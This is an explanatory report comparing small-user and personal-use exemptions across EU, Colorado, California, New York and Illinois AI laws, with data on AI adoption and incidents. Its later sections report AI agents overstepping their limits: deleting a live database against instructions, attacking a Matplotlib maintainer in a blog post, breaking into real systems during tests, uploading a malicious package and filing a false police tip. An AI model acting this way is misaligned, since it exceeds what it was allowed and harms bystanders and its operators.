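Legislators have written all four forms of exemption into AI law. The European Union exempts people who use AI for personal purposes and gives small companies lighter duties. California and New York regulate the developers of the largest models and put most of the duties on those with high revenue. Colorado partly exempted small employers in 2024, then dropped the exemption in 2026 and reduced the law's requirements for everyone. A court order currently bars Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the law against anyone.

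### Personal use in Europe

The EU AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as tools for hiring and school admissions. It also requires labels on some AI-generated content. Most duties fall on providers, the EU's term for developers, and some fall on deployers. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the Act's wording as amended in July 2026. Under Article 3(4), someone who uses AI in "a personal non-professional activity" is not a deployer. Article 2(10) also exempts individuals whose use is purely personal from deployers' obligations. This scope exclusion applies however powerful the system is.

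Suppose a family uses an AI tool to rank applicants for a nanny job. From December 2027, a company that hires this way will have to follow the provider's instructions, have a trained person oversee the tool and tell applicants about it. The family probably won't have to do any of this, because hiring help for one's own home isn't a business activity. But an applicant whom the tool wrongly ranks last loses the job either way. OSHA's policy of exempting household employers similarly leaves housekeepers with less protection than a company's employees.

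The company that sells the tool has no such exemption. It will have to assess and reduce the tool's risks, check its training data, keep technical records, write instructions and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. These duties don't depend on who buys the tool, so the applicant keeps some protection.

The Act doesn't define "personal" or "professional", so some cases are hard to classify. For example, the unpaid secretary of a cycling club might make a realistic fake video of the mayor praising the club's annual race and post it on the club's page. Since August 2026, deployers have had to disclose that such videos are artificial. The better reading is that the club must label the video, although the secretary isn't a professional, which suggests an exemption. The secretary made the video for the club, and the club can be a deployer because the definition includes organizations.

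If the secretary posted the same video on a personal page as a joke, the AI Act's exemption would probably apply, even if just as many people saw it. Data protection law would treat the two posts alike, because Bodil Lindqvist lost that law's household exemption when she published to an indefinite number of people. The AI Act's exemption seems to depend on why someone uses AI, not how many people see the result, unless judges read "personal" as narrowly as they did in her case.

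A hobbyist who downloads an open-weight model and chats with it at home has no duties under the Act. If she builds her own chatbot on the model, gives it a name and lets the neighbors use it for free, she still seems to be outside the Act, because she isn't supplying it commercially and the neighbors aren't deployers. But if a local plumber starts using the chatbot to answer customers, the hobbyist has supplied it to a deployer under her own name. Under the Act's wording, that can make her a provider even though nobody paid her.

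Articles 2(10) and 3(4) exempt only people who use AI, so a hobbyist who becomes a provider can't rely on them. The Act separately excludes systems released under free and open-source licenses, but not high-risk systems or those with transparency duties, such as chatbots that talk to the public. The hobbyist would at least have to make sure that the plumber's customers know they are talking to a machine. Few hobbyists will realize this, and a regulator is unlikely to find out if they don't comply.

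The exemption matters most for a ban that took effect on December 2, 2026, on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban by supplying a system for that purpose, or one that foreseeably makes such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. Use is banned only where "the deployer" uses the system for that purpose. A teenager at home who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate is arguably not a deployer, in which case the AI Act wouldn't prohibit it. A court might hold that harming someone else is never purely personal, and national criminal law may also apply. But the people most likely to make such pictures are individuals at home, and the Act restricts them mainly by regulating the companies that supply their software.

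### Lighter duties for small companies in Europe

The EU does not exempt small companies from its duties for high-risk AI. A startup with three employees that sells a hiring tool must manage the tool's risks, just like a large software company. The rules are tiered by company size, though, so the startup gets simpler paperwork and lower fines.

In EU law, a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) has fewer than 250 workers and either a yearly turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A large company that breaches the duties for high-risk AI systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For an SME, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000. The lower limit protects small firms from ruinous fines but leaves all their duties in place, so the people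 their systems affect lose less protection than they would under an exemption.

The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this relief to "small mid-caps", which are too big to be SMEs but have fewer than 750 workers and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. For a company with 600 workers and a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for the same breach fell from €15 million to €3 million. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* says that mid-caps can also use a simplified form for technical documentation and get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under official supervision. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* adds that their quality management requirements are lighter. Some of the relief for small companies in Europe now covers employers about 75 times as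 large as the biggest farm that the small farm rider protects.

The amendments also helped companies of every size by postponing the high-risk duties. The duties for uses such as hiring, education and credit were due to start on August 2, 2026, and now start on December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys, they start in August 2028, a year later than planned. In *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), ACT, a trade group for app developers, says it had told policymakers that the duties were disproportionate for small companies. That may be true, but the delay helps the largest providers just as much. The European Commission made a better case for the delay when it said that the technical standards companies need for compliance weren't ready.

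The delay will have effects after 2027 because the Act generally applies to older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly after the duties begin. A hiring tool put on the market in November 2027 can stay outside the rules until its design changes significantly, much as old American tractors stayed in use without roll bars. This gap should close faster because companies update software far more often than farmers rebuild tractors. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without a redesign.

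The amendments also narrowed or softened some duties for everyone. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a "safety component", unless its failure would endanger people. Employers, who previously had to ensure "to their best extent" that their staff understood AI well enough, now have to take measures to support that understanding without guaranteeing any particular level. This is one of the few duties the Act places on a ten-person accounting firm that uses a general chatbot for client work.

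### Colorado drops its threshold

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, applied to AI that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Those with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees were exempt from running a risk management program, assessing the impact of each system and publishing a statement about the systems they used. They still had to tell people about the AI, explain adverse decisions, and let people correct their data and appeal.

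This exemption applied only if a small deployer didn't train the system on its own data, used it as the developer intended, and gave consumers any impact assessment the developer had supplied. The developer's paperwork replaced the small firm's own. The condition on training was reasonable, because the developer's assessment would no longer describe a system that the firm had trained on its own data.

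The Colorado General Assembly's 2025 bill *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems* would have raised the exemption limit from fewer than 50 employees to fewer than 500, then lowered it to 250 in April 2028 and 100 a year later. Companies would have had to count employees worldwide, and a small subsidiary using its parent company's system would have had to count the whole group's staff. The bill would also have removed exempt deployers' duty to let people correct their data or appeal.

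The bill had a better test for small developers. It would have exempted a developer from some disclosure duties if it had less than $10 million from outside investors, less than $5 million in yearly revenue, and systems that made no more than 10,000 consequential decisions a year. The decision limit would have fallen to 2,500 by 2029. Bradford recommends this kind of limit, because the number of decisions is close to the number of people a faulty system could harm. A headcount test would exempt a two-person tenant-screening service that scores 100,000 applicants.

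The bill failed, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed the 2024 act to June 2026. Sponsors introduced its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 1, 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14. One senator and six representatives voted against it on final passage, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), has no size threshold. A deployer is any "person doing business in Colorado" that uses a covered system, and reports of an exemption for firms with fewer than 40 employees are wrong. But the legislature also dropped the duty of reasonable care and the requirements for risk management programs and impact assessments, so an exemption would spare small firms much less than before.

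Consider a landlord with three apartments who asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants and follows its ranking. From January 2027 the landlord will have to do the following:

- Tell applicants about the AI beforehand, for which a prominent public notice is enough.
- Within 30 days of turning someone down, explain the decision and the AI's part in it, and how to ask for more information.
- On request, explain how to correct wrong personal data, and offer a review by a trained person with authority to change the decision, as far as this is "commercially reasonable".
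- Keep records for three years.

The chatbot's developer will probably have no duty to provide documentation. The act requires it only from developers who marketed, configured or licensed their system for such decisions, and most developers of general chatbots have not. A landlord who uses a free chatbot will have the same duties toward applicants as one who buys specialized screening software, but won't get the instructions and list of known limitations that come with that software.

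For small firms, Colorado's new act resembles the lighter rule in the workshop example. But its lighter requirements apply to firms of every size, so a bank with 40,000 employees no longer has to check a system for discrimination before using it. A person who is denied a loan will learn that AI was involved, but usually only after the decision.

Existing discrimination law still applies, and the new act divides fault between developers and deployers according to what each did. It also voids contract terms that make one pay for the other's discrimination. That should help small deployers, who usually have to accept the developer's contract as written.

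The act's exclusions are based on industry instead of size. Most of it doesn't apply to health care providers and insurers that are subject to the federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. A one-doctor clinic and a hospital chain are excluded on the same terms. Insurers regulated under a separate Colorado law on algorithms count as complying in their insurance business. These businesses are excluded because another regulator already supervises them, though health privacy law protects patients' data and wasn't designed to detect unfair decisions.

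### What Colorado can enforce

Only the attorney general can enforce the new act, and for now a court has barred him from doing so. According to *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note*, an analysis by the legislature's nonpartisan staff (Armstrong and Vivek, 2026), a federal court ordered him on April 27, 2026, not to start enforcing the 2024 act or any legislation amending it. The order lasts until he has finished writing rules and the court has ruled in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that enforcement was still suspended.

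The first condition may soon be met. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists August 11 for the first draft and October 26 for the hearing, and the law requires final rules by January 1, 2027. The second condition has no deadline, so the act could take effect in January with duties that nobody can enforce. This limits enforcement as the small farm rider does, but it is temporary and covers firms of every size. The act also gives rejected applicants no private right to sue under it.

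Even after the order ends, the attorney general must, until 2030, give a firm notice and 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible, unless the firm broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. The 60-day period helps a small landlord who forgot to post a notice more than it helps an applicant who has already rented somewhere worse.

The budget is also small. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for 0.4 of a full-time post, which Armstrong and Vivek explain pays for a lawyer to write the rules in the 2026–27 budget year. The act adds no staff the following year. The department will handle complaints with its existing budget and choose among these and its other complaints about deceptive business practices. Armstrong and Vivek assume that companies will obey the law and that few court cases will follow. Small users are unlikely to hear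 from the department unless somebody complains, and an applicant who never learns about the chatbot has no reason to complain.

From 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many actions he has brought and how many cure periods he has offered, separately for developers and deployers. Legislators will be able to see whether enforcement has stopped, but the report needn't give the size of the firms.

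### Thresholds for the largest developers

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, deals with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. It applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company that only uses such a model, or a person who runs one at home, has no duties under the law.

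All of these developers must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only "large" ones, with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident has therefore broken the law but can't be penalized under it, much like a small farm that breaks OSHA's rules.

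This matters for a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and little to sell yet, because its model could be as dangerous as a larger rival's. It hardly affects small businesses, since training a model of that size costs far more than most companies could pay.

New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, originally used a better measure. The legislature's first version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue limit. A shared threshold is easier for companies to follow, but it leaves the same gap for developers that spend heavily on training and earn less than the limit.

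The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The rule has no revenue limit, so it can apply to a developer with no revenue. The provider of such a model must test it for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

### Thresholds borrowed from older laws

Many size limits in AI law come from older laws that its drafters amended or built on. California's rules on automated decisions, which take effect on January 1, 2027, are part of the state's consumer privacy law and apply only to businesses that law already covers. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a business is exempt unless it has yearly revenue above about $28 million, has personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns more than half of its revenue from selling or sharing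 such information.

The landlord with three apartments would therefore have duties in Colorado but none under these California rules. The California rules cover only systems that replace human judgment, so they wouldn't apply to a large landlord either if a person really made the decision. Colorado's act also covers tools that influence a person's decision, and Zweifel-Keegan points out that it applies to nonprofits.

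The limit of 100,000 consumers makes more sense for AI than the revenue limit, since it will cover the two-person screening service. But legislators chose it to protect personal data, and a company can hold very little data and still use AI to reject most of its job applicants.

Employment laws reach much smaller firms. Illinois put its AI rules into its Human Rights Act, which covers anyone who employs at least one person in the state for 20 weeks of the year. Since January 2026, these employers may not use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, or use ZIP codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait. They must also tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion. California's civil rights agency applies its rules on automated hiring tools to employers with at least five employees.

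A bakery in Illinois with two employees is subject to an AI law but not to the main federal law against job discrimination, which covers only employers with at least 15 employees. The bakery can comply with the AI law by not using AI to hire. If it does use AI, an applicant who suspects discrimination can complain to the state's Department of Human Rights and may later go to court. Enforcement therefore depends less on inspectors than farm regulation does, but it only works if the employer gives notice that it uses AI.

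An AI law can also exempt small firms without mentioning size if it relies on another law that has a size limit. Mills reports that since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has required employers to disclose in their mass-layoff notices whether AI was involved. Federal law generally requires those notices only from employers with 100 or more workers. If a firm with 30 employees replaces ten of them with software, it doesn't have to file a notice, so the disclosure requirement doesn't apply.

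### Federal preemption

Congress could override state AI laws with federal law, which is called preemption. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, though the laws would have stayed on the books. The provision would have protected the largest AI companies as well as the smallest, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

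In December 2025 President Trump ordered his staff to draft a new preemption proposal. The order says a patchwork of state laws makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". It lists areas where the proposal should leave state laws alone, such as child safety, but it doesn't limit the relief to startups or other small firms.

The complaint has some merit, because learning what fifty states require is a fixed cost that weighs most on small companies. But Congress could deal with that by exempting small firms from other states' paperwork or by writing one national standard. Stopping enforcement of state rules without a federal replacement would help small companies mainly by removing protection from the people they make decisions about.

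### What the lobby groups want

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks Colorado to delay the duties for at least 12 months after the final rules come out (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general had informally promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The Chamber replies that this promise doesn't bind him or a successor. It asks him to put the policy into the rules if he can't grant a delay, which is a sensible request for a business to make. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other groups also complained about the short time to comply and possible conflicts with existing laws.

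The Chamber also wants the state to estimate what the rules will cost businesses, and the state should do so. A published estimate by size of firm would show whether small deployers need lighter duties, which a general complaint about burdens can't show. One draft rule gives deployers 15 days to respond when a consumer asks for a list of every third party that holds relevant data about them. A landlord with three apartments may have to list only one screening company, while a bank with hundreds of suppliers has a much longer list but also a legal department to compile it.

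Another dispute is about when AI has influenced a decision. Under the draft, the attorney general would presume that it has if someone reviewed the AI's output about a person and the decision matched it. The deployer could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer had independently considered substantial information. Crenshaw objects that the presumption applies even when a trained reviewer agrees with the software for good reasons. The objection is strongest for small firms, because a landlord who decides alone and keeps few notes would struggle to prove independent judgment. Without some presumption, though, any deployer could avoid the law by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

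Consumer groups think the draft is too weak. The privacy organization EPIC submitted comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for the harm they cause. The groups support the rules as a step forward but want fewer loopholes.

Both sides mostly argue about duties for firms of all sizes. Rejection harms a tenant just as much whether the landlord owns three apartments or 3,000, which is a reason to require cheap steps, such as a posted notice and a short letter, from every landlord. Requiring a yearly impact assessment from a landlord with three apartments would be much harder to justify.

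The table lists the main exemptions by size or type of user.

| Law | Who is exempt | From what | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, personal use | Individuals using AI for personal, non-professional purposes | Deployers' duties | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, company size | SMEs and small mid-caps | Some paperwork and the highest fines | National authorities |
| Colorado, 2024 act (replaced) | Deployers with fewer than 50 employees, on conditions | Risk program, impact assessments, public statement | Attorney general |
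| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Nobody by size; parts of health care and insurance | Most of the act | Attorney general, currently under a court order not to |
| California automated-decision rules (from January 2027) | Businesses below all three privacy-law limits | All of the rules | State privacy agency and attorney general |
| California SB 53 | Developers without a frontier model | Frontier duties | Attorney general |
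| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less | Risk plan and civil penalties | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Developers without a frontier model or with revenue of $500 million or less | Safety plan and incident reports | Attorney general, with a new state oversight office |
| Illinois employment rules | Employers with no employee in the state for 20 weeks of the year | Notice and discrimination rules for AI | Department of Human Rights and the courts |
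| California employment rules | Employers with fewer than five employees | Discrimination rules for automated hiring tools | Civil Rights Department and the courts |

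## How far does the comparison with farms and small firms hold for AI?

Exempting small users from an AI law makes sense if they can do only limited harm, or if supervising them costs more than it saves. Small farms largely meet the first condition. A fatal accident there kills one or two people, usually the farmer or a relative, and a missing guard on one farm doesn't make the next farm more dangerous. A small user of AI may be able to harm more people, including strangers, and one user's mistake may make others' use more dangerous. AI is also harder to observe in use than a tractor, and it changes much faster.

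### Who uses AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses with employees whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages the results of the six surveys up to October 4, 2026, by firm size.

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
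| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Large firms are the most likely to use AI, but among firms with fewer than 50 employees, size makes almost no difference. These small firms make up 95 percent of American employers, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note. At these adoption rates, an agency that supervised only firms with 50 or more workers would miss more than nine in ten of the employers that use AI. It would still cover about four in five of the people whose employer uses AI, because more than half of employees work for firms with at least 250 workers.

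Small firms have only recently started using AI in larger numbers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that AI use grew between December and May in firms with 20 or more employees but did not change significantly in smaller ones. Fewer than 20 percent of firms with one to four employees used AI during that period.

Other surveys give much higher figures. In the Federal Reserve's *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026), 46 percent of firms with fewer than 500 employees said in the fall of 2025 that the business or its employees used AI. The Census figure for firms of all sizes was about 18 percent at the end of 2025. The Federal Reserve's 6,525 firms were not a random sample, so firms interested in technology may have been more likely to answer. Allen suggests that firms answering the Census may count only substantial use, and notes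 that some employees use AI without their managers' knowledge. An owner could therefore mistakenly tell an inspector that the firm doesn't use AI.

Surveys of individuals avoid that problem. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) shows that between August 2024 and November 2025, the share of workers who used generative AI for their jobs rose from 33 to 41 percent, and the share of adults who used it outside work rose from 36 to 50 percent. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, cites later research that put the American figure for use at work at 43 percent in early 2026. Private individuals are therefore by far the largest group of small users, as they are for ladders and lawn mowers.

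Most small firms seem to use AI for fairly harmless tasks. In the Federal Reserve survey, 83 percent of the firms that used AI used it for writing or marketing, and only 7 percent had fully integrated it into their business. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 57 percent of firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that, among firms that used AI or planned to, the human resources department was involved in 53 percent of large firms, compared with 26 percent of firms overall. Large firms are therefore more likely than small ones to use AI in hiring decisions, which can do serious harm to an outsider.

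### How small firms check the output

In the British survey, 84 percent of firms that used AI reported at least some human input or checking, which could range from a careful review to a quick look. Very small firms often adopted AI by trial and error, and one owner called the process "completely ad-hoc and arbitrary" because the company was small. Most firms bought ready-made tools, and many were unclear about the technology behind them.

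Interviews give a better idea of what checking involves. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria in 2023. They found that making a draft good enough to send to a client was usually harder than generating it. Workers compared the output of several tools, looked for real sources when the software's references failed, and did some tasks without AI. When the software lacked enough information about local institutions or languages, they rewrote the text or gave up on it.

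The person using AI in these businesses often also had to answer to the client, which gave them a good reason to check its work. This resembles RAND's speculation that small workshops are safer when the owner works in them. But this reason to check applies only to mistakes that a client would notice. A landlord has much less reason to check whether a chatbot ranked an applicant fairly, because a rejected applicant never becomes a customer. The interviews also cover only 21 businesses and the AI models of 2023, so they can't show how often small firms check today's models.

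### Who gets hurt by careless use?

People cause harm with AI through carelessness or crime, and an exemption for small users mainly affects the careless ones. Hacking and fraud would still be illegal, and an extortionist would ignore a requirement to complete an impact assessment.

Careless use of AI is best documented among lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer at a small New York firm relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the firm and two of its lawyers. The client's injury claim also failed, but for a different reason.

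Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of more than a thousand cases with invented citations and similar errors. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford examined more than a hundred American cases from it and found that about nine in ten of the lawyers involved worked alone or in small firms. Most American law firms are small, so they would appear in it often even if all lawyers were equally careless. But solo lawyers also have no junior colleagues to check a citation, just as few small workplaces have a safety specialist.

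Opposing lawyers catch these mistakes because they have a strong reason to check the citations. Judges can then penalize a solo lawyer as easily as a partner in a large firm. Few other people harmed by a small firm's AI have a lawyer checking its output.

The best-known discrimination cases over AI involve software suppliers. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, was turned down for an apartment after SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, gave her a low score. She had a housing voucher that would have paid much of her rent. She and another plaintiff argued that the score ignored vouchers and gave too much weight to credit history. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting fault. Such cases are weak evidence of how often small landlords discriminate with AI, because a lawyer can recover far more from a supplier with thousands of customers than from the owner of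 three apartments, and a tenant may never learn that a chatbot ranked the applications.

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, cause another kind of accident. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's agent when it deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. He recovered the data, and the harm fell mainly on his own business, much as most people who die on small farms are the ones who run them.

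In another case, in February 2026, an AI agent offered a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used programming library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it, and the agent then published a blog post attacking his character. The person running the agent, a stranger to Shambaugh, later contacted him but remained anonymous. Private individuals could already insult people online, but this owner had apparently left a program to do it unsupervised. An agent like this can harm a stranger in another city, which farm machinery rarely does.

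The comparison with farms therefore fits only some uses of AI. An owner who loses a database risked mainly the firm's own property. The tenant and the volunteer never agreed to any risk, so they are more like the neighbors whose wells a workshop pollutes.

### How much damage can one person do?

One person with an AI agent can attack many organizations at once. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent to break into computer networks, steal data and write ransom demands. The attacks affected at least 17 organizations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic concluded that one operator could now do what had previously taken a team.

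Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organizations on computer security, described attacks of this kind on November 24 in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The agency had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers combined programs designed for authorized security tests with "cheap, capable open models", or bought illegal access to commercial models. The programs work faster than a human attacker, search more thoroughly and cost little to run on many targets.

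The NCSC also gave reasons not to exaggerate the danger. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, their programs were easy to detect, and ordinary security measures would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. It is also unclear how many of the attackers were small users. The FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the program the NCSC found most prominent.

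These attacks are crimes, so they are no argument against exempting a careful bakery from AI paperwork. They do bear on who should be able to get a capable model, which is a question for developers, and on how well small firms protect themselves. The NCSC warned that attackers could now find a forgotten password key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. If that key opens a dentist's patient files, the dentist's neglect harms the patients. Exempting the dentist from data security rules would therefore matter here, though exempting them from an AI law may not.

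Evidence from biology is more reassuring. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks like those needed to build a virus, either with access to AI models or with only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. A large effect of AI on what untrained people can do in a laboratory should have shown up in this trial.

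The trial can't rule out a smaller effect, because so few people succeeded in either group that it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The result is good evidence about the mid-2025 models used in the trial, but weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

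Bradford's assumption that a small firm can do only a little harm still roughly holds for a landlord with three apartments, who can wrongly reject only a limited number of applicants. It fails for hacking, where an exemption based on headcount would put the extortionist with 17 victims in the same category as a self-employed gardener who uses AI to write invoices.

### Accidents at the largest developers

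Several of the best-documented accidents with AI agents in 2026 happened at very large companies. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

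Other large developers had similar accidents. CNN reported in August that a model from Meta had also entered another company's systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes further cases in which the company's models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In July one of them submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall effects of its models' actions minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal tests.

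These companies employ safety specialists, yet they still connected models to the internet by mistake or failed to notice what the models had done. Large developers, like small users, can be careless with AI. They also test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before anyone else can use them, so their mistakes can involve more capable systems than any small firm has.

The published accidents don't show that small users are safer, though. Large developers keep detailed logs, employ people to read them, and face pressure to publish what they find. A plumber whose AI agent submitted a false tip to the police might never find out, and would have little reason to announce it. Large companies would look worse in a count of published accidents, just as large farms would in a count of OSHA investigations, because those are the places where somebody investigates.

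### When many users make the same mistake

Farm accidents are mostly independent of each other. If a farmer in Iowa forgets to shut off an auger, a farmer in Ohio is no more likely to forget. AI users often depend on the same few models, so a flaw in one model can affect thousands of users at once. Small firms are especially exposed because most buy ready-made tools. In the British survey, 71 percent of the firms that used text-generating AI had bought it ready to use, and only 14 percent had developed or adapted it themselves.

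Suppose that each landlord in a city wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten, and that a good applicant tries five landlords. If the landlords make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject the applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same chatbot, and it ranks an applicant the same way every time, the chance rises to 1 in 10. The landlords make the same number of mistakes in total, but the same applicants are rejected each time.

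In this example, no landlord does more harm than before, and an inspector visiting one of them would find nothing unusual. Bradford's model compares costs and benefits firm by firm, so the problem would not show up there either. To find it, a regulator would have to examine the chatbot or the results for many landlords together.

A single supplier can affect a very large number of people. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant, Derek Mobley, claims that Workday's screening software, which many employers use, discriminates against older people. In 2025 a federal court in California let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period covered by the case. A biased tool used on that scale could do far more harm than any single employer, though the figure doesn't show that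 any rejection was unfair.

Product safety is a closer comparison for AI than farm inspection is. Tractors without rollover bars all had the same defect, and Sweden dealt with it by changing the tractors. Unlike a tractor, an AI model can change for all its users overnight when its developer updates it. An update can fix or introduce a flaw in thousands of small firms at once.

### Can anyone see it?

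An inspector who visits a farm can see that a machine is missing its guard, but AI use leaves much less to inspect. A landlord can paste rental applications into a chatbot on a phone and copy down the ranking. The developer may have a record of the conversation if the model runs on its servers, but if the landlord runs an open-weight model on a home computer, there may be no record outside the house.

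The harm from AI is also often invisible. A death on a small farm leaves a death certificate, but a woman who doesn't get an apartment knows only that someone else got it. She can't see how the landlord's chatbot treated other applicants.

Public incident databases do little to fill this gap. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, names the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the people harmed in each case, but has no standard entry for how many people the deployer employs. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor that gathers cases from news reports and sorts them by features such as industry and type of harm, but it doesn't include the deployer's size either. A researcher could look up the size of a well-known company, but often can't when the deployer is an unnamed landlord or the person who ran the agent in the Matplotlib case.

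Adding a size field would help only a little, because both databases rely heavily on journalism, and newspapers are more likely to report a mistake by Google than one by a three-person letting agency. A count by size would therefore partly measure newsworthiness. Charlotin's database is more useful because courts publish their decisions whether or not a case is newsworthy, and readers can often find out how large a lawyer's firm is.

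Like the missing farm data, this gap makes it hard to say whether small users need more supervision. The farm gap is narrower, because officials know roughly how many people die on farms, though often not how many worked there or which safety failure killed them. Nobody knows even roughly how many people small deployers harm with AI. However, the small farm rider bars OSHA from surveying exempt farms, while the AI databases just don't collect employer size, so governments could start asking for it without repealing any law.

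### How quickly the hazard changes

A tractor is about as dangerous this year as it was last year, so evidence from one decade was still useful in the next, and the slow pace of farm regulation was less harmful than it might have been. AI use and capability, however, both change within months. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the share of British businesses using AI rose from 16 to 32 percent in a year, and that it reached 45 percent in real estate, where tenant screening takes place.

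The NCSC's statements in the fall of 2026 show how quickly an official assessment can become outdated. On November 3 its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Software companies were finding and repairing far more weaknesses than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them. Three weeks later the agency reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

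On December 1, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the testers had not planted a flaw for the models to find. The NCSC advised organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to repair weaknesses within hours. A hospital with a security team may manage that, but a ten-person accounting firm probably can't unless its software supplier does the work.

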